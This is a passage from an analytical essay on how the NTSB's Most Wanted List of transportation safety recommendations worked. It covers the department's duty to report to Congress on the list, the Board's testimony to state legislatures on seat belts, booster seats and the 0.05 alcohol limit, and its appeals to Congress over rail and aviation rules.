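The NTSB has continued to publicise its recommendations without a list. The table compares its activity in the first two years, using figures from the NTSB's *2024 Annual Report to Congress* and *Annual Report to Congress 2025*.

| Activity | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| News releases and media advisories | 74 | 66 |
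| Media mentions (print, broadcast and online) | more than 657,400 | more than 685,000 |
| Views of the agency's posts on X | more than 16.3 million | more than 34 million |
| Public webinars and virtual meetings | 88 | 58 |
| Testimony or other support to state legislative committees | 23 | 19 |
| Email notifications to stakeholders | 34, reaching more than 123,000 | 37, reaching more than 145,430 |

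Both years came after the list ended, so the table cannot show what difference ending it made. The NTSB got more attention in 2025 while holding fewer webinars and supporting fewer state committees. Accidents probably drew much of that attention. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people aboard. The NTSB issued urgent recommendations in March and says the Secretary of Transportation acted on them immediately. As with the ValuJet fire, the agency's influence is difficult to separate from that of a disaster in the news.

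The staff who ran the campaigns have also changed. In 2024 the Safety Advocacy Division still existed and helped with more than 239 advocacy and outreach activities, including a road safety webinar series with over 1,200 registrants and a traffic safety event for more than 400 students on the Wind River Reservation in Wyoming. The 2025 report lists four divisions in the communications office, none of them a Safety Advocacy Division. The Government and Industry Affairs Division now reports much of the outreach. The whole agency shrank from a high of 445 employees in fiscal year 2024 to 416 at the end of September 2025 because of departures and a federal hiring freeze, according to NTSB's *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026).

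The NTSB continued to contact recipients of its recommendations directly. In 2025 its staff held about 60 outreach meetings with them and followed up by email or phone 138 times. This fits recipients' earlier statements to GAO that the NTSB pursued its recommendations with them whether or not there was a list.

Advocacy groups probably lost more. In 2024 the NTSB added a "Safety Issues" section to its website for important recommendations that still need action, which staff can add to and update. The section is more flexible than a list fixed for two years, and Homendy had wanted that flexibility. But campaigners could once tell a legislature that the Board had voted to put an issue among its top ten, and a place on a web page that can keep growing is unlikely to carry the same weight.

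## The Transportation Department's duty to report on the list

For most of the list's history, adding a recommendation to it had one legal consequence. From December 2003 to May 2024, the Secretary of Transportation had to report to Congress every year on each listed recommendation addressed to the department. Congress added this requirement to an older duty to answer the NTSB's recommendations, which applies whether or not they are on the list.

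### The 90-day reply

The older duty is in section 1135 of Title 49, the part of the U.S. Code that covers transportation. When the NTSB sends the Secretary a recommendation, the Secretary must reply formally in writing within 90 days. The reply must state whether the department intends to adopt all, part or none of the recommendation. It must include a proposed timetable for anything the department accepts and detailed reasons for anything it refuses. The NTSB then makes the recommendation and the reply public.

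The section doesn't require the department to agree, so a reasoned refusal within 90 days complies as fully as a promise to write a rule. AIN (2007), an aviation trade publication, reported that NTSB Chairman Mark Rosenker told a House hearing on the list in 2007 that the FAA's first reply had typically taken 97 days over the previous five years. That one-week delay was a minor problem compared with what happened after the first reply. At the time of the hearing, the FAA had 376 open recommendations, and the NTSB rated its response to 97 of them as unacceptable.

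### GAO's 1996 audit

GAO had examined the FAA's follow-through a decade earlier, at Congress's request. GAO's *Aviation Safety* (1996) covered 256 recommendations that GAO, the NTSB and the Transportation Department's inspector general made between 1990 and 1994, including some on the NTSB's list. The FAA generally agreed with the recommendations and had implemented 64 percent of them, but it often missed its time frames and failed to set completion dates. It met the time frames for only a third of the recommendations from GAO and the department, according to Aviation Week's *Report Says the FAA Is Slow to Adopt Recommendations*.

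The 64 percent figure combines three sources, so it does not show how listed recommendations fared. It is also less damning than it looks, because the recommendations were between two and six years old when GAO reported, and the NTSB's later guidance allows a regulator six to ten years to act. The missing dates are more serious, since the law already required a timetable whenever the department accepted a recommendation. Without a timetable, nobody can say that a regulator is late, even if it postpones an accepted measure for years.

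GAO made three recommendations to the Secretary:

- The FAA's first replies to GAO and the NTSB should include target dates for the actions it agreed to take.
- The department should answer congressional committees about GAO's reports within the 60 days that the law allows.
- The FAA should periodically check in the field whether critical safety recommendations had solved the underlying problem, and report the results to Congress and to the body that made the recommendation.

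The last of these addressed a weakness in relying on written replies. FAA headquarters can finish its part by issuing a rule or instruction before airports or inspectors carry it out.

The department agreed with all three recommendations but offered little new action. It said that giving milestones was already its policy and that FAA offices already monitored implementation continuously, so neither additional action on milestones nor a new regular reporting process was needed. GAO noted that the department had missed the 60-day deadline for four of the next five reports that contained recommendations. GAO still recorded all three recommendations as "Closed – Implemented". A count of implemented recommendations can therefore include some for which the recipient only said that it was already doing what the auditors asked.

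### Why Congress wanted a report on the list

Congress took seven years to create the regular report that the department had considered unnecessary. An annual report to Congress on NTSB recommendations had existed since 1981. In its last form, it contained only the previous year's recommendations and copies of the department's replies, so Congress saw each recommendation once, no matter how long it stayed open.

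On 6 December 2003 Congress replaced this with a report on the list. By 1 February each year, the Secretary of Transportation had to give Congress and the NTSB the regulatory status of every listed recommendation made to the department or one of its agencies. The Secretary had to keep reporting on each one until the department took final regulatory action or the Secretary stated in a report that it should take none.

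The notes in the U.S. Code record the change without explaining it, but the rest of the 2003 law suggests a reason. The law also ordered status reports on open recommendations about 15-passenger vans, railroad grade crossings and medical certificates for commercial drivers. If one of those reports was more than 30 days late, the NTSB had to notify two congressional committees. Congress seems to have wanted to track old recommendations that had stalled, and the list had already picked some out. Congress originally set both kinds of report to end in 2008, but in December 2006 it removed the end date for the report on the list.

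Under the condition for ending a report, a Secretary who refused a recommendation outright could stop reporting on it, while one who was still considering it had to report again every February. The duty therefore gave the department a reason to reach a decision, but not to adopt the recommendation.

### What the department told Congress

The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Status of Actions Addressing the Safety Issue Areas* (2016) is dated 8 April 2016, more than two months after the deadline. It is about 80 pages long and has a chapter for each of the ten issue areas on that year's list. Each chapter reprints the NTSB's general summary of the problem and describes what the DOT agencies were doing about it.

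This arrangement did not fit the law well. Congress had asked for the status of each recommendation, but the NTSB had reorganised the list around broad subjects in 2011, and the department followed the NTSB's headings. The department described its duty more loosely, as reporting "the status of actions responding to" the list. The FAA's part of the chapter on fatigue identifies no NTSB recommendation by number, so a member of Congress could not have used it to work out which ones the FAA had adopted, postponed or refused.

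The FAA instead described its activities. It planned to propose rules on whether ferry flights, which reposition an aircraft, should count towards a pilot's duty limits. It estimated that more than 100,000 people had completed its two-hour online course on fatigue, and it mentioned posters, articles and a web application about alertness. In March 2015 it had started to screen all pilots for sleep apnoea at their medical examinations, and it referred 979 for fuller evaluation that year. The report gives more substantial measures, such as the screening, much the same treatment as the posters, and it does not indicate that the list prompted any of the FAA's measures.

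The FMCSA, the truck and bus regulator, did account for one numbered recommendation. In H-10-009, issued in 2010, the NTSB asked for all motor carriers to adopt a fatigue management programme based on North American guidelines, which the FMCSA had developed with Canadian partners. The guidelines cover training for drivers, their families and managers, trip scheduling, and screening for sleep disorders. Carriers did not have to use them.

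On 3 February 2014 the FMCSA told the NTSB that the programme had been launched and asked it to close the recommendation. The NTSB declined, and on 13 May it downgraded the FMCSA's response from acceptable to unacceptable because it believed that voluntary, unmonitored adoption would not deal adequately with tired drivers. In the 2016 report the FMCSA acknowledged this concern but said that it still had "an insufficient basis" for a rule requiring every interstate carrier to set up a programme.

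Congress therefore learned that the two agencies disagreed, and broadly why. But nearly two years after the downgrade, neither agency had changed its position, and the report to Congress mostly repeated the FMCSA's position. The report would have been more useful to the NTSB if the FMCSA had been required to state what evidence would have justified a rule.

The same chapter contains two cases where legislation had more effect. The NTSB wanted interstate carriers to fit electronic logging devices, which record drivers' hours. The FMCSA had issued a rule in December 2015, partly to meet statutory requirements, and most drivers who kept duty records had to use the devices by December 2017. The FRA was drafting a rule on railroads' fatigue management plans because a 2008 law required one. The rule was still a draft eight years after the law passed, but the FRA could not answer Congress as the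 FMCSA had answered the NTSB.

Later editions kept the 2016 format, which seems to have left another gap in the reporting. The law required the Secretary to keep reporting on a listed recommendation until the department had settled it, even if the NTSB had since taken it off the list. But the introduction to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Status of Actions Addressing NTSB Safety Issue Areas*, the edition for the 2017–2018 list, gives only the ten current headings, which no longer included "Promote Completion of Rail Safety Initiatives" from the 2016 list. Unless the recommendations under that heading also belonged under another, they probably dropped out of the report whether or not the FRA had acted.

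The January 2022 edition, the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Actions to Address the NTSB's Most Wanted List* (2022), was on time. The department again said that it described its activities for each item on the list. By then the list carried 175 recommendations to all recipients, according to the NTSB's *2021–2022 Most Wanted List of Transportation Safety Improvements and Corresponding Safety Recommendations*, down from 268 on the previous list.

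There is little sign that the duty sped up adoption. The department had been sending these reports for over a decade when GAO interviewed five of its agencies for a 2020 report, and none of them said that putting a recommendation on the list had influenced its actions. The annual summary of current work probably took some staff time and carried little risk for the agencies. Members of Congress could have raised that risk by questioning officials about the unresolved items, but the law did not require a hearing.

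### Recipients outside the duty

Section 1135 applies only to the Secretary of Transportation. It doesn't require state governments, manufacturers, railroads, airlines or trade associations to answer the NTSB, or to report to Congress when recommendations to them are on the list. Some of the list's most prominent requests, such as a lower alcohol limit for drivers, were directed at state legislatures, which the section doesn't cover.

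The duty did not cover the Coast Guard either, which regulates vessel safety but belongs to the Department of Homeland Security. The Transportation Department therefore left vessels out of its reports and explained the omission in a footnote. The Coast Guard could have acted on "Improve Passenger and Fishing Vessel Safety," one of the ten items on the final list, but Congress would have had to learn about that work from another source.

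### Since the list ended

The U.S. Congress repealed the duty in the *FAA Reauthorization Act of 2024*, which became law on 16 May 2024, five months after the NTSB announced the end of the programme. The same section, headed "Most Wanted List", also repealed the 2018 requirement for the NTSB to publish its selection method. A summary of the act by the House Transportation Committee Democrats mentions only the repeal of the publication requirement and gives no reason for it. The end of the list is the obvious explanation, but the department still had unsettled recommendations from earlier lists, and it no longer had to report on those either.

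The U.S. Department of Transportation may have stopped reporting before the duty was repealed. In April 2026 its web page about the requirement, *DOT Response to the Most Wanted List*, still described the duty as binding and linked only to the January 2022 report. Two more reports were due before the repeal, in February 2023 and February 2024. The department may have sent them to Congress without posting them, but the page doesn't mention either one.

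The 2024 act also gave the NTSB a reporting duty. In its annual report to Congress, the Board must now list each recommendation to the Secretary or the Coast Guard that it closed as unacceptable in the previous 12 months. It must include any explanation it received and its own reasons, including why any alternative measures the recipient took were inadequate. The new report covers the Coast Guard and gives both sides of a dispute, which the department's reports rarely did. A case like the FMCSA's partial ban on phones, which the NTSB closed as a failure, would now need a public justification. However, Congress receives the explanation only after the NTSB has given up on the recommendation.

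Other reports to Congress on NTSB recommendations continue, but each covers a narrow field. The railroad report has a separate legal basis in the 2008 rail safety law. Its 2022 edition is the Federal Railroad Administration's *2022 Actions to Implement Unmet Statutory Mandates and Address Open Recommendations* (2023).

| Report to Congress | Created | Recommendations covered | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
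| Transportation Department, on the list | 2003 | Listed recommendations to the department | Repealed in May 2024 |
| Transportation Department, on pipelines | 2002 | Those made in the previous year, with the replies | Still in law |
| Transportation Department, on airlines | 2010 | Those it has accepted but not completed, and those it refused in the previous year | Still in law |
| FRA, on railroads | 2008 | Open railroad safety recommendations | Edition for 2022 published in December 2023 |
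| NTSB annual report | 2024 | Those to the department or Coast Guard closed as unacceptable in the previous 12 months | Still in law |

The airline report is the closest substitute for the one Congress repealed. It must give a completion date for each recommendation the department has accepted and explain any missed deadline, which is more specific than the old duty to report "regulatory status". None of the department's remaining reports is devoted to roads, where nearly all transportation deaths occur. A highway recommendation such as H-10-009 would now reach Congress through one of these reports only after the NTSB had closed it as unacceptable.

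## Testimony to state legislatures

The states had no duty to respond to the NTSB, but the agency aimed much of its list at them. Nearly all transportation deaths happen on roads, where state law sets the rules for seat belts, child passengers, new teenage drivers and blood alcohol limits. States also set many of the rules for recreational boating. In NTSB (2008), Mark Rosenker, then acting chairman, said that life-saving highway legislation "is best done at the State level".

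### The separate state list

In September 2007 the list held 46 recommendations, 37 to federal agencies and nine to the states, according to NTSB's *Most Wanted Transportation Safety Improvements* (2007), the slides from that month's Board meeting. NTSB reported that the nine state recommendations, each with many recipients, together asked for about 400 separate improvements in the states and territories. They fell under six headings: child passengers, seat belts, young drivers, school buses at railroad crossings, recreational boating and "hard core" drinking drivers. "Hard core" drinking drivers were repeat offenders and people caught with a blood alcohol concentration of at least 0.15 percent.

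The Board judged each state's response separately. At the 2007 meeting, staff proposed closing the child-passenger recommendation for Oregon and Virginia and keeping it open for Florida, whose alternative approach they found acceptable so far. They rated the responses of Puerto Rico and the US Virgin Islands unacceptable. A recommendation to all the states could therefore stay open for many years even as more states adopted it. The Board took an item off the list only when most states had acted, as it did in 2008 with safety training for people who rent personal watercraft.

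Some requests covered several measures at once. The recommendation on hard-core drinking drivers described a model programme with 11 elements, including sobriety checkpoints and limits on plea bargains, and the NTSB accepted eight as enough. By late 2008 five states had adopted at least eight, and none had adopted all 11.

The Advocacy Division, headed by Kevin Quinlan, had seven people for this work. Steve Blackistone handled relations with state and local governments. Other staff specialised in boating, alcohol, and seat belts and child seats, and one tracked bills. The division could not follow every legislature closely, so it also pressed states by comparing them with one another. In 2008 Rosenker named the five states that had adopted the fewest listed items (Arizona, Arkansas, Montana, North Dakota and South Dakota) and the four that had adopted the most. He then challenged the governors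 of two of the leading states, New Jersey and Tennessee, to do more about hard-core drinking drivers.

### What a witness said

Both Board members and NTSB staff testified. On 20 March 2007 Danielle Roeber, an NTSB specialist in alcohol and occupant protection, spoke in favour of House Bill 802 before a New Hampshire House committee. New Hampshire had no seat-belt law for adults and the lowest belt use in the country. The NTSB wanted primary enforcement, which lets police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt, rather than secondary enforcement, which requires another reason for the stop.

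*Testimony of Danielle E. Roeber* (2007) gave the committee four reasons to pass the bill. Seat belts cut the risk of death for people in front seats by 45 percent. People who do not wear them are more likely to speed or drive drunk. People not involved in a crash pay nearly three-quarters of its cost, mostly through insurance premiums, taxes and delays. Finally, belt use was 85 percent in states with primary enforcement and 74 percent in those with secondary enforcement.

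The 11-point gap is between different states, whose drivers may have had different habits before any law passed. Roeber had better evidence from states that had recently switched to primary enforcement, where seat belt use rose by almost 5 to almost 18 percentage points.

Most of Roeber's figures came from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the DOT agency for vehicle and road safety, so a legislator could have obtained them without the NTSB. The Board added an endorsement from an agency with no programme or commercial interest to defend. Roeber also told the committee that the bill "costs nothing", although enforcing it would cost money. The bill did not become law.

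### Whether this was lobbying

A federal official who urges state legislators to pass a particular bill comes close to lobbying, which Congress has restricted for NHTSA. The U.S. Code's *Restriction on lobbying activities*, enacted in June 1998, bars NHTSA from spending its appropriations on activity designed to urge a state or local legislator to support or oppose a pending proposal. According to a House statement reproduced by Vote Smart, a website that collects politicians' records, NHTSA had been sending staff to state capitols to promote motorcycle-helmet laws, at a cost of tens of thousands of dollars. The law still allows federal officials to testify if a member of the legislature or a state executive office invites them.

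The restriction applies only to NHTSA's money. The Board could therefore campaign on subjects where NHTSA had to be careful, and it put motorcycle safety on the list in 2010. The U.S. Code's *Reports, studies, and retrospective reviews* requires the Board to report periodically to Congress, federal agencies, and state and local authorities concerned with transportation safety. In those reports it must "advocate meaningful responses" that make similar accidents less likely, and propose corrective action. This duty dates back to the law that made the NTSB independent.

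This permits the Board to argue for its recommendations, including to states, but does not mention bills. The NTSB is also subject to section 1913 of Title 18, which bars federal agencies from spending appropriated money to influence legislation without express authorisation from Congress. Since 2002 the ban has covered attempts to influence state officials as well as members of Congress. Officials may still answer a legislator's request or ask for legislation through official channels. The NTSB can argue that its duty to advocate provides the authorisation, but testifying by invitation is safer. Roeber thanked the committee for inviting her.

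The Board sometimes gave states its views without being asked. As chairman, Ellen Engleman wrote to the governors and legislative leaders of the 29 states with secondary seat-belt laws, according to the trucking magazine FleetOwner. The allowance for official channels probably covers such letters.

Relying on invitations limited the NTSB more than the law did. A committee usually wants a witness after a member has introduced a bill and secured a hearing. The NTSB could strengthen a campaign that had reached this stage, but where no legislator would sponsor a bill, it had to rely on letters and the press.

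### Booster seats

In 1996 the NTSB asked the states to require booster seats, which raise a child so that an adult belt fits properly. The agency said that children wearing only an adult belt were 3.5 times more likely to suffer abdominal injuries than those in boosters, and four times more likely to suffer head injuries. According to ISHN (2009), the issue was added to the list in 1997, although the first heading with the word "child" in the NTSB's archive is from 1999.

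The NTSB wanted states to require booster seats through age seven. No state met this recommendation in 1996. The number that did reached 18 by September 2007, 21 plus the District of Columbia in November 2008, and 26 in September 2009. By then, another 21 states had weaker booster-seat laws that ended at a younger age, bringing the total with any such law to 47.

The Board then turned to Arizona, Florida and South Dakota, the three states without a law. In a report published by the public broadcaster WVIA (2009), a South Dakota opponent called it ludicrous to make laws telling parents what to do, and doubted that pressure from Washington would have much effect. Florida state senator Thad Altman expected his colleagues to support a law eventually. He thought the NTSB's position and testimony from parents of injured children would help persuade them.

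Altman's comment is useful because a legislator named the NTSB as an influence, but he was predicting how others would vote and also credited the parents. All states and territories now have child passenger safety laws, according to *Child Passengers*, a web page from GHSA, the association of state highway safety offices. The requirements still differ by age, weight and height.

### Seat belts

The list included mandatory seat-belt use until 1993. Primary enforcement of seat-belt laws had its own heading from 2002 through 2010. Roeber told the New Hampshire committee that no other item on the list could save as many lives.

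When Engleman sent her letters, 20 states had primary enforcement seat belt laws. By November 2008 there were 26, and no state had passed one that year. The NTSB's slides give much lower numbers, three in 1997 and 12 in 2007, probably because they count only laws that covered every seat. The 2007 figure matches the 11 states and the District of Columbia that had primary enforcement for every seat in 2008.

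The 2007 slides also include before-and-after counts for the other state requests. The last column of the table gives the increase divided by the number of years.

| What the NTSB asked the states to adopt | Number at the start | Number in 2007 | Average increase per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone restrictions for novice drivers | 2 (2003) | 13 | 2.8 |
| Safety instruction before renting a personal watercraft | 12 (1998) | 35 | 2.6 |
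| Recreational boating safety measures | 1 (1993) | 35 | 2.4 |
| Limits on teenage drivers' passengers | 15 (2002) | 24 | 1.8 |
| Booster seats | 0 (1996) | 18 | 1.6 |
| Primary seat-belt enforcement | 3 (1997) | 12 | 0.9 |
| Model programme on hard-core drinking drivers | 0 (2000) | 5 | 0.7 |

All seven laws were on the list, but the fastest spread about four times as quickly as the slowest. A law's subject therefore seems to have mattered more than its presence on the list. Legislators were more willing to restrict teenagers and people renting watercraft than to let police stop any adult for not wearing a seat belt. The two slowest laws were also the most demanding, since one had to cover every seat and the other required eight separate measures.

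The list also covered administrative licence revocation, which lets officials suspend a driver's licence without waiting for a court if the driver fails or refuses an alcohol test. It had its own heading from 1990 to 1997 and later became one of the 11 elements of the model programme. The NTSB's archive does not include the number of states that adopted it.

### The 0.05 blood-alcohol limit

In 2013 the NTSB recommended that states lower the legal blood alcohol limit for drivers from 0.08 to 0.05 percent. It argued that a driver at 0.05 has significantly worse depth perception and slower reactions, and that fatal crashes in other industrialised countries had fallen as soon as they adopted the limit. Utah's 0.05 law took effect on 30 December 2018. By late October 2026 no other state had adopted that limit, according to *Utah's stricter alcohol limit linked to lasting drop in alcohol-related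 crashes* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a nonprofit research organisation.

Utah's law provided American evidence for the campaign. An early evaluation found a substantial drop in fatal crashes in the law's first year, but the effect on alcohol-related crashes was unclear. Angela Eichelberger of IIHS and the independent researcher Scott Tippetts then studied the first four years. The earlier work had relied on police reports of alcohol, but Eichelberger and Tippetts also counted drivers whose positive test results reached the crash report later and drivers who refused a test. They found that the share of crashes involving alcohol was nearly 9 percent lower after the law took effect, and 12 percent lower among crashes with injuries.

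The researchers also compared Utah with Arizona, Colorado and Idaho, where alcohol-related crashes became more common over the same period. Relative to these states, Utah's share fell by 12 to 21 percent.

The result for single-vehicle crashes at night, a common stand-in for drunk driving that does not depend on police testing, was inconclusive. When the researchers left out the pandemic months, the fall within Utah was larger but no longer statistically significant because there were fewer data. Utah passed the law more than a year before it took effect, and the researchers treated that period separately because some drivers may have changed their habits early. They could not adjust for the many residents who do not drink for religious reasons. The effect in other states could therefore be smaller, or it could be larger, since Utah had fewer drunk-driving crashes to prevent. The study is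 fairly good evidence that the law worked, but it was not designed to explain why Utah passed it.

Other states have considered the limit repeatedly. NTSB's *Official Testimony*, a log of Board members' appearances, lists testimony by Thomas Chapman on impaired-driving bills in Hawaii every year from 2023 to 2026, in Connecticut from 2023 to 2025, and in Washington in 2024 and 2025. In March 2026 he also testified on an Alaska bill to lower the blood-alcohol limit. Most of these appearances came after the list ended, so the agency did not need it to get a hearing.

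Washington came closest to following Utah. On 28 January 2026 its Senate passed a 0.05 bill by 26 votes to 23, the first such bill to clear either chamber. The bill stalled in a House committee four weeks later. HeraldNet's *State's drunk driving limit will not be lowered this year* (2026) reported that the committee's chair, Roger Goodman, supported the bill but could not find enough votes among his fellow Democrats, and that he hoped to win approval in 2027.

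Senator Curtis King, a Republican who opposed the bill, doubted it would work and wanted more state troopers and drunk-driving patrols. Another opponent in the Senate called it a "business killer" for bars and wineries, according to KNKX's *Lower drunk driving limit approved by WA Senate* (2026). In the House, Representative Dan Griffey asked whether a lower limit would add to the backlog of blood samples. The Spokesman-Review's *Lower standard for DUI in Washington sputters* reported that the State Patrol had 16,870 samples waiting and that a typical result took 12 to 21 months.

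The NTSB's expertise is relevant to King's first doubt, and the Utah results partly answer it. The Board has much less expertise in bar revenue or a state laboratory's capacity, so its witnesses could be right about the crash risk and still lose the vote.

### Whose campaign it was

Washington had many other advocates for a lower limit. The bill's sponsor, John Lovick, was a former state trooper who had promoted the idea for several years. The governor and AAA Washington, the motorists' association, also supported it. The state's traffic safety commission reported that 936 people died from 2020 to 2024 in crashes involving a driver who had been drinking, 156 of them in crashes where an impaired driver was below 0.08. The commission also paid for a poll in which support for the lower limit rose from 54 to 71 percent after people heard about its likely effects. The log lists no appearance by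 a Board member in Washington in 2026, although Chapman had testified on the same bill in the Senate a year earlier.

National groups were at least as active as the NTSB on the older laws. Mothers Against Drunk Driving lobbied for tougher alcohol laws in many of the same legislatures and, unlike the NTSB with its small Washington staff, had local members who could speak to their own representatives.

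Federal money is an even stronger rival explanation. Many states kept a limit of 0.10 for years, and 0.08 became universal only in 2005, after the federal government made it a condition of receiving certain highway funds. No such condition applies to the 0.05 limit, and only one state has adopted it in 13 years. The comparison is imperfect because many states had already chosen 0.08, and a 0.05 limit affects people who do not think of themselves as drunk drivers. But it suggests that the threat of losing highway funds can influence states much more than a recommendation.

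Congress also used rewards, offering extra grants in the 2005 federal highway act to states with primary seat-belt laws and to states that required booster seats. Any rise in the number of these laws over the next few years could therefore reflect the grants, the NTSB's campaign or both. Despite both, no state adopted primary enforcement in 2008.

A researcher could estimate the effect of the NTSB's testimony by comparing bills on which it testified with bills on which it did not, matched by sponsors, party in control, local lobby and federal money at stake. The result could still mislead, because committees invite witnesses when a bill has some support, which would make testimony look more effective than it was. The NTSB also pursued the states that had resisted longest, which would bias the result the other way.

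Another approach would compare the state recommendations on the list with those the NTSB left off. In September 2007, nine of its 39 open recommendations to states were listed. If states adopted those nine faster than the other 30 after listing, but not before, that would be some evidence that the list had an effect. But the NTSB chose issues partly for their public visibility, so the comparison would also have to account for how much attention each issue already had.

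A simpler test would be whether states acted faster after an issue joined the list. The NTSB's slides give only the first and last counts, so they cannot show whether primary seat-belt laws, for example, spread faster after 2002. Annual counts could show this, and ending the comparison before the 2005 grants would remove one rival explanation.

No published study appears to have made any of these comparisons. Researchers have mostly asked whether the laws reduced crashes, as IIHS did in Utah. The NTSB's records contain part of the material for a better test. NTSB's *State-by-State Status of "Most Wanted List" Recommendations* (2004), for example, rates each state separately on booster seats, seat belts and teenage driving. A researcher would still have to add the dates of each state's laws and of the hearings at which the NTSB appeared.

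## Appeals to Congress when a regulator would not act

The NTSB could take a recommendation rejected by one state legislature to other states, but when a federal regulator rejected one, it could either wait for the agency to change its mind or ask Congress to overrule it. Some of the list's best-known items became law because Congress overruled a regulator, usually soon after a serious accident.

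### How a refusal reached Congress

Regulators often decline to act because they must show that a rule is worth its cost. Randy Babbitt, who ran the FAA from 2009 to 2011, told Featherston, Sterman and colleagues that every rule the FAA proposes has to go to the White House's Office of Management and Budget with a cost-benefit analysis. The television journalists, who worked with Indiana University students on the investigation *Up in the Air*, also read the correspondence on aviation recommendations where the NTSB had rated the FAA's response unacceptable. They found references to cost-benefit analysis in at least 29 cases and the word "cost" in 90.

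Congress does not have to show that a safety measure is worth its cost. When it orders a regulator to act, the regulator no longer makes that judgment and decides only how to carry out the measure. However, a loosely worded mandate can give the regulator much of that choice back, so the NTSB has an interest in the wording of a bill as well as in its passage.

The NTSB cannot introduce a bill, but it can testify and answer lawmakers' questions. In about 2008, it testified to the Senate about its request for a system to warn pilots directly of possible runway collisions. It had made the request more than seven years earlier, and the FAA had begun to evaluate suitable technology only in the previous few years. Congress can learn from such testimony how long a regulator has delayed, which the regulator is unlikely to volunteer.

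Elaine Weinstein, the former head of the NTSB's safety advocacy division, told News21 in 2010 that many recommendations would not have closed acceptably without action by Congress. She knew their history well and, given her former job, had little reason to credit Congress. But nobody can know what the regulators would have done without a mandate. Her claim is most convincing where a regulator had refused in writing, and less so where it was already moving slowly towards a rule.

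### Train crews' hours

Weinstein's remark was about the limits on train crews' working hours. The NTSB placed recommendations to reduce those hours on the list in 1999 and again in 2006, according to News21. In the NTSB's archive, every list from 1990 to 2002 has a heading on fatigue and working hours in all modes of transport. From 2003 to 2005 the heading covered only aviation, shipping and pipelines.

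Congress had set the limits on train crews' hours by statute, so the FRA could not rewrite them. The NTSB had to persuade Congress, regardless of the FRA's view. In October 2008 the Rail Safety Improvement Act barred railroads from scheduling workers for 16-hour shifts and required train drivers to have ten hours of rest before coming on duty.

News21 did not connect the change with any particular accident. The House had passed a rail safety bill in October 2007 and the Senate had passed its own version in August 2008, so some reform of working hours was already likely. The second listing came only about a year before the House vote, so the list may have helped, although the law had not changed in the nine years after the first listing.

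### Positive train control

The same 2008 act ordered railroads to install positive train control, which the NTSB had first recommended in 1970. The technology was on every list from 1990 to 2007, at first under the heading "Positive Train Separation". The FRA had not refused it, and in November 2004 the NTSB rated the FRA's response acceptable but said implementation was too slow.

On 12 September 2008 a commuter train ran a red signal at Chatsworth in Los Angeles and hit a freight train, killing 25 people. Congress passed the Rail Safety Improvement Act within three weeks, and it became law on 16 October. The act required positive train control by the end of 2015 on main lines that carried passengers or the most dangerous chemicals.

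This is the clearest example of an accident coming just before a mandate, but it does not prove that the collision caused the mandate, because both houses had already passed a bill. The collision probably hurried the final agreement and made it harder for railroads to argue for weaker terms. The NTSB's long campaign may explain why lawmakers had a specific technology to require.

The NTSB put train control back on the list in 2013. Congress had already required railroads to install the system by a set deadline, so the NTSB now used the list to press the railroads that were going to miss it. The 2015 heading was "Implement Positive Train Control in 2015", and "Fully Implement Positive Train Control" was still a heading in 2019–2020. The NTSB removed the subject from the list in 2021, after the railroads had finished the work.

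### Fuel tanks after TWA Flight 800

TWA Flight 800, a Boeing 747, exploded off Long Island on 17 July 1996 after fuel vapour ignited in the tank at the centre of the wing, killing all 230 people aboard. That year the NTSB asked the FAA for measures to keep flammable vapour out of the tanks of large aircraft. Airlines could take some quickly, such as loading chilled fuel to keep the tank cool. Others, such as inerting, required a redesign. Inerting fills the empty part of a tank with nitrogen-enriched air so that the vapour cannot burn. The subject was on the Most Wanted List from 1997 to 2007.

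The FAA never adopted the quick measures. By November 2005 the Board had closed that recommendation as unacceptable action, according to Defense Daily's report on the Board's meeting about the list that month. The FAA did more about the redesign, developing an inerting system by about 2002, but it did not propose a rule requiring one until 14 November 2005. The Board rated this response as acceptable but too slow.

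The Board's staff also thought the proposal was too narrow because it covered only aircraft with heat-generating equipment beneath the centre tank, about a third of the fleet. Defense Daily pointed out that a faulty fuel pump could ignite vapour in any tank, as in the 1990 explosion of a Philippine Airlines 737. The FAA issued its final rule in July 2008, 12 years after the TWA explosion, and the heading did not appear on that year's list.

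The FAA acted without an order from Congress. The accident led to the recommendation and, within about a year, its place on the list, but a rule did not follow quickly. The FAA seems to have moved once it had an inerting system that was practical for airliners, so the engineering may have mattered more than the publicity.

The list may have affected the timing of the proposal. The FAA issued it the day before the Board met to review the list. On 4 November, 11 days before the meeting, it had also published a proposal on another listed subject, the certification of aircraft for icing conditions. The timing may be a coincidence, but agency officials would have had good reason to want something to report. If the meeting acted as a deadline, it probably brought the proposals forward by weeks rather than years.

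### Child seats on aircraft

The NTSB first asked for child restraints on aircraft in 1979 and added the request to its Most Wanted List in 1999. News21 reported that investigators had described babies being thrown about the cabin when their mothers could not hold on to them. But no accident led Congress to pass a mandate, and the FAA opposed one on safety grounds.

In August 2005 the FAA withdrew an early notice of a possible rule, and in October it told the NTSB that it would not require restraints for infants. Children under two could fly free on a parent's lap, but a rule would make parents buy them a seat. The FAA argued that some families would then drive instead, and that more infants would be killed or injured overall because driving is more dangerous than flying. It relied on two academic studies of how much travellers switched from flying to driving after the attacks of 11 September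 2001.

Board members criticized this evidence at the November 2005 meeting. Ellen Engleman Conners said that anything based on data from after the attacks needed significant review, presumably because people had other reasons to avoid flying at the time. Deborah Hersman pointed out that neither study dealt with the deaths of children. She also noted that the FAA had raised the argument about switching to cars only against child seats, although new security measures might also have put people off flying. When the FAA offered to educate parents instead, Hersman replied that "the requirement is what makes people change their behavior".

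Her point about consistency was fair, but it did not show that the FAA was wrong. A mandate would save lives only if it prevented more infant deaths on aircraft than it caused on the roads. Few infants die in airline accidents that others survive, so even a small shift to driving could cancel the benefit. The net effect depends on how many families would switch to driving, how far they would drive and how much a child seat improves an infant's chances in a crash. Defense Daily's account of the meeting includes no NTSB estimate of any of these.

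The FAA objected that the measure would kill more children than it saved. The NTSB normally leaves costs to the bodies that receive its recommendations, but this objection was about safety, so that policy did not excuse the NTSB from answering it. The NTSB could have commissioned its own study of the question. Without one, it was asking Congress or the public to trust its judgement over a regulator's calculation.

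The NTSB dropped the recommendation in 2006. Weinstein told News21 that the agency did not want to give up but frequently had to "agree to disagree".

### Cockpit displays of nearby aircraft

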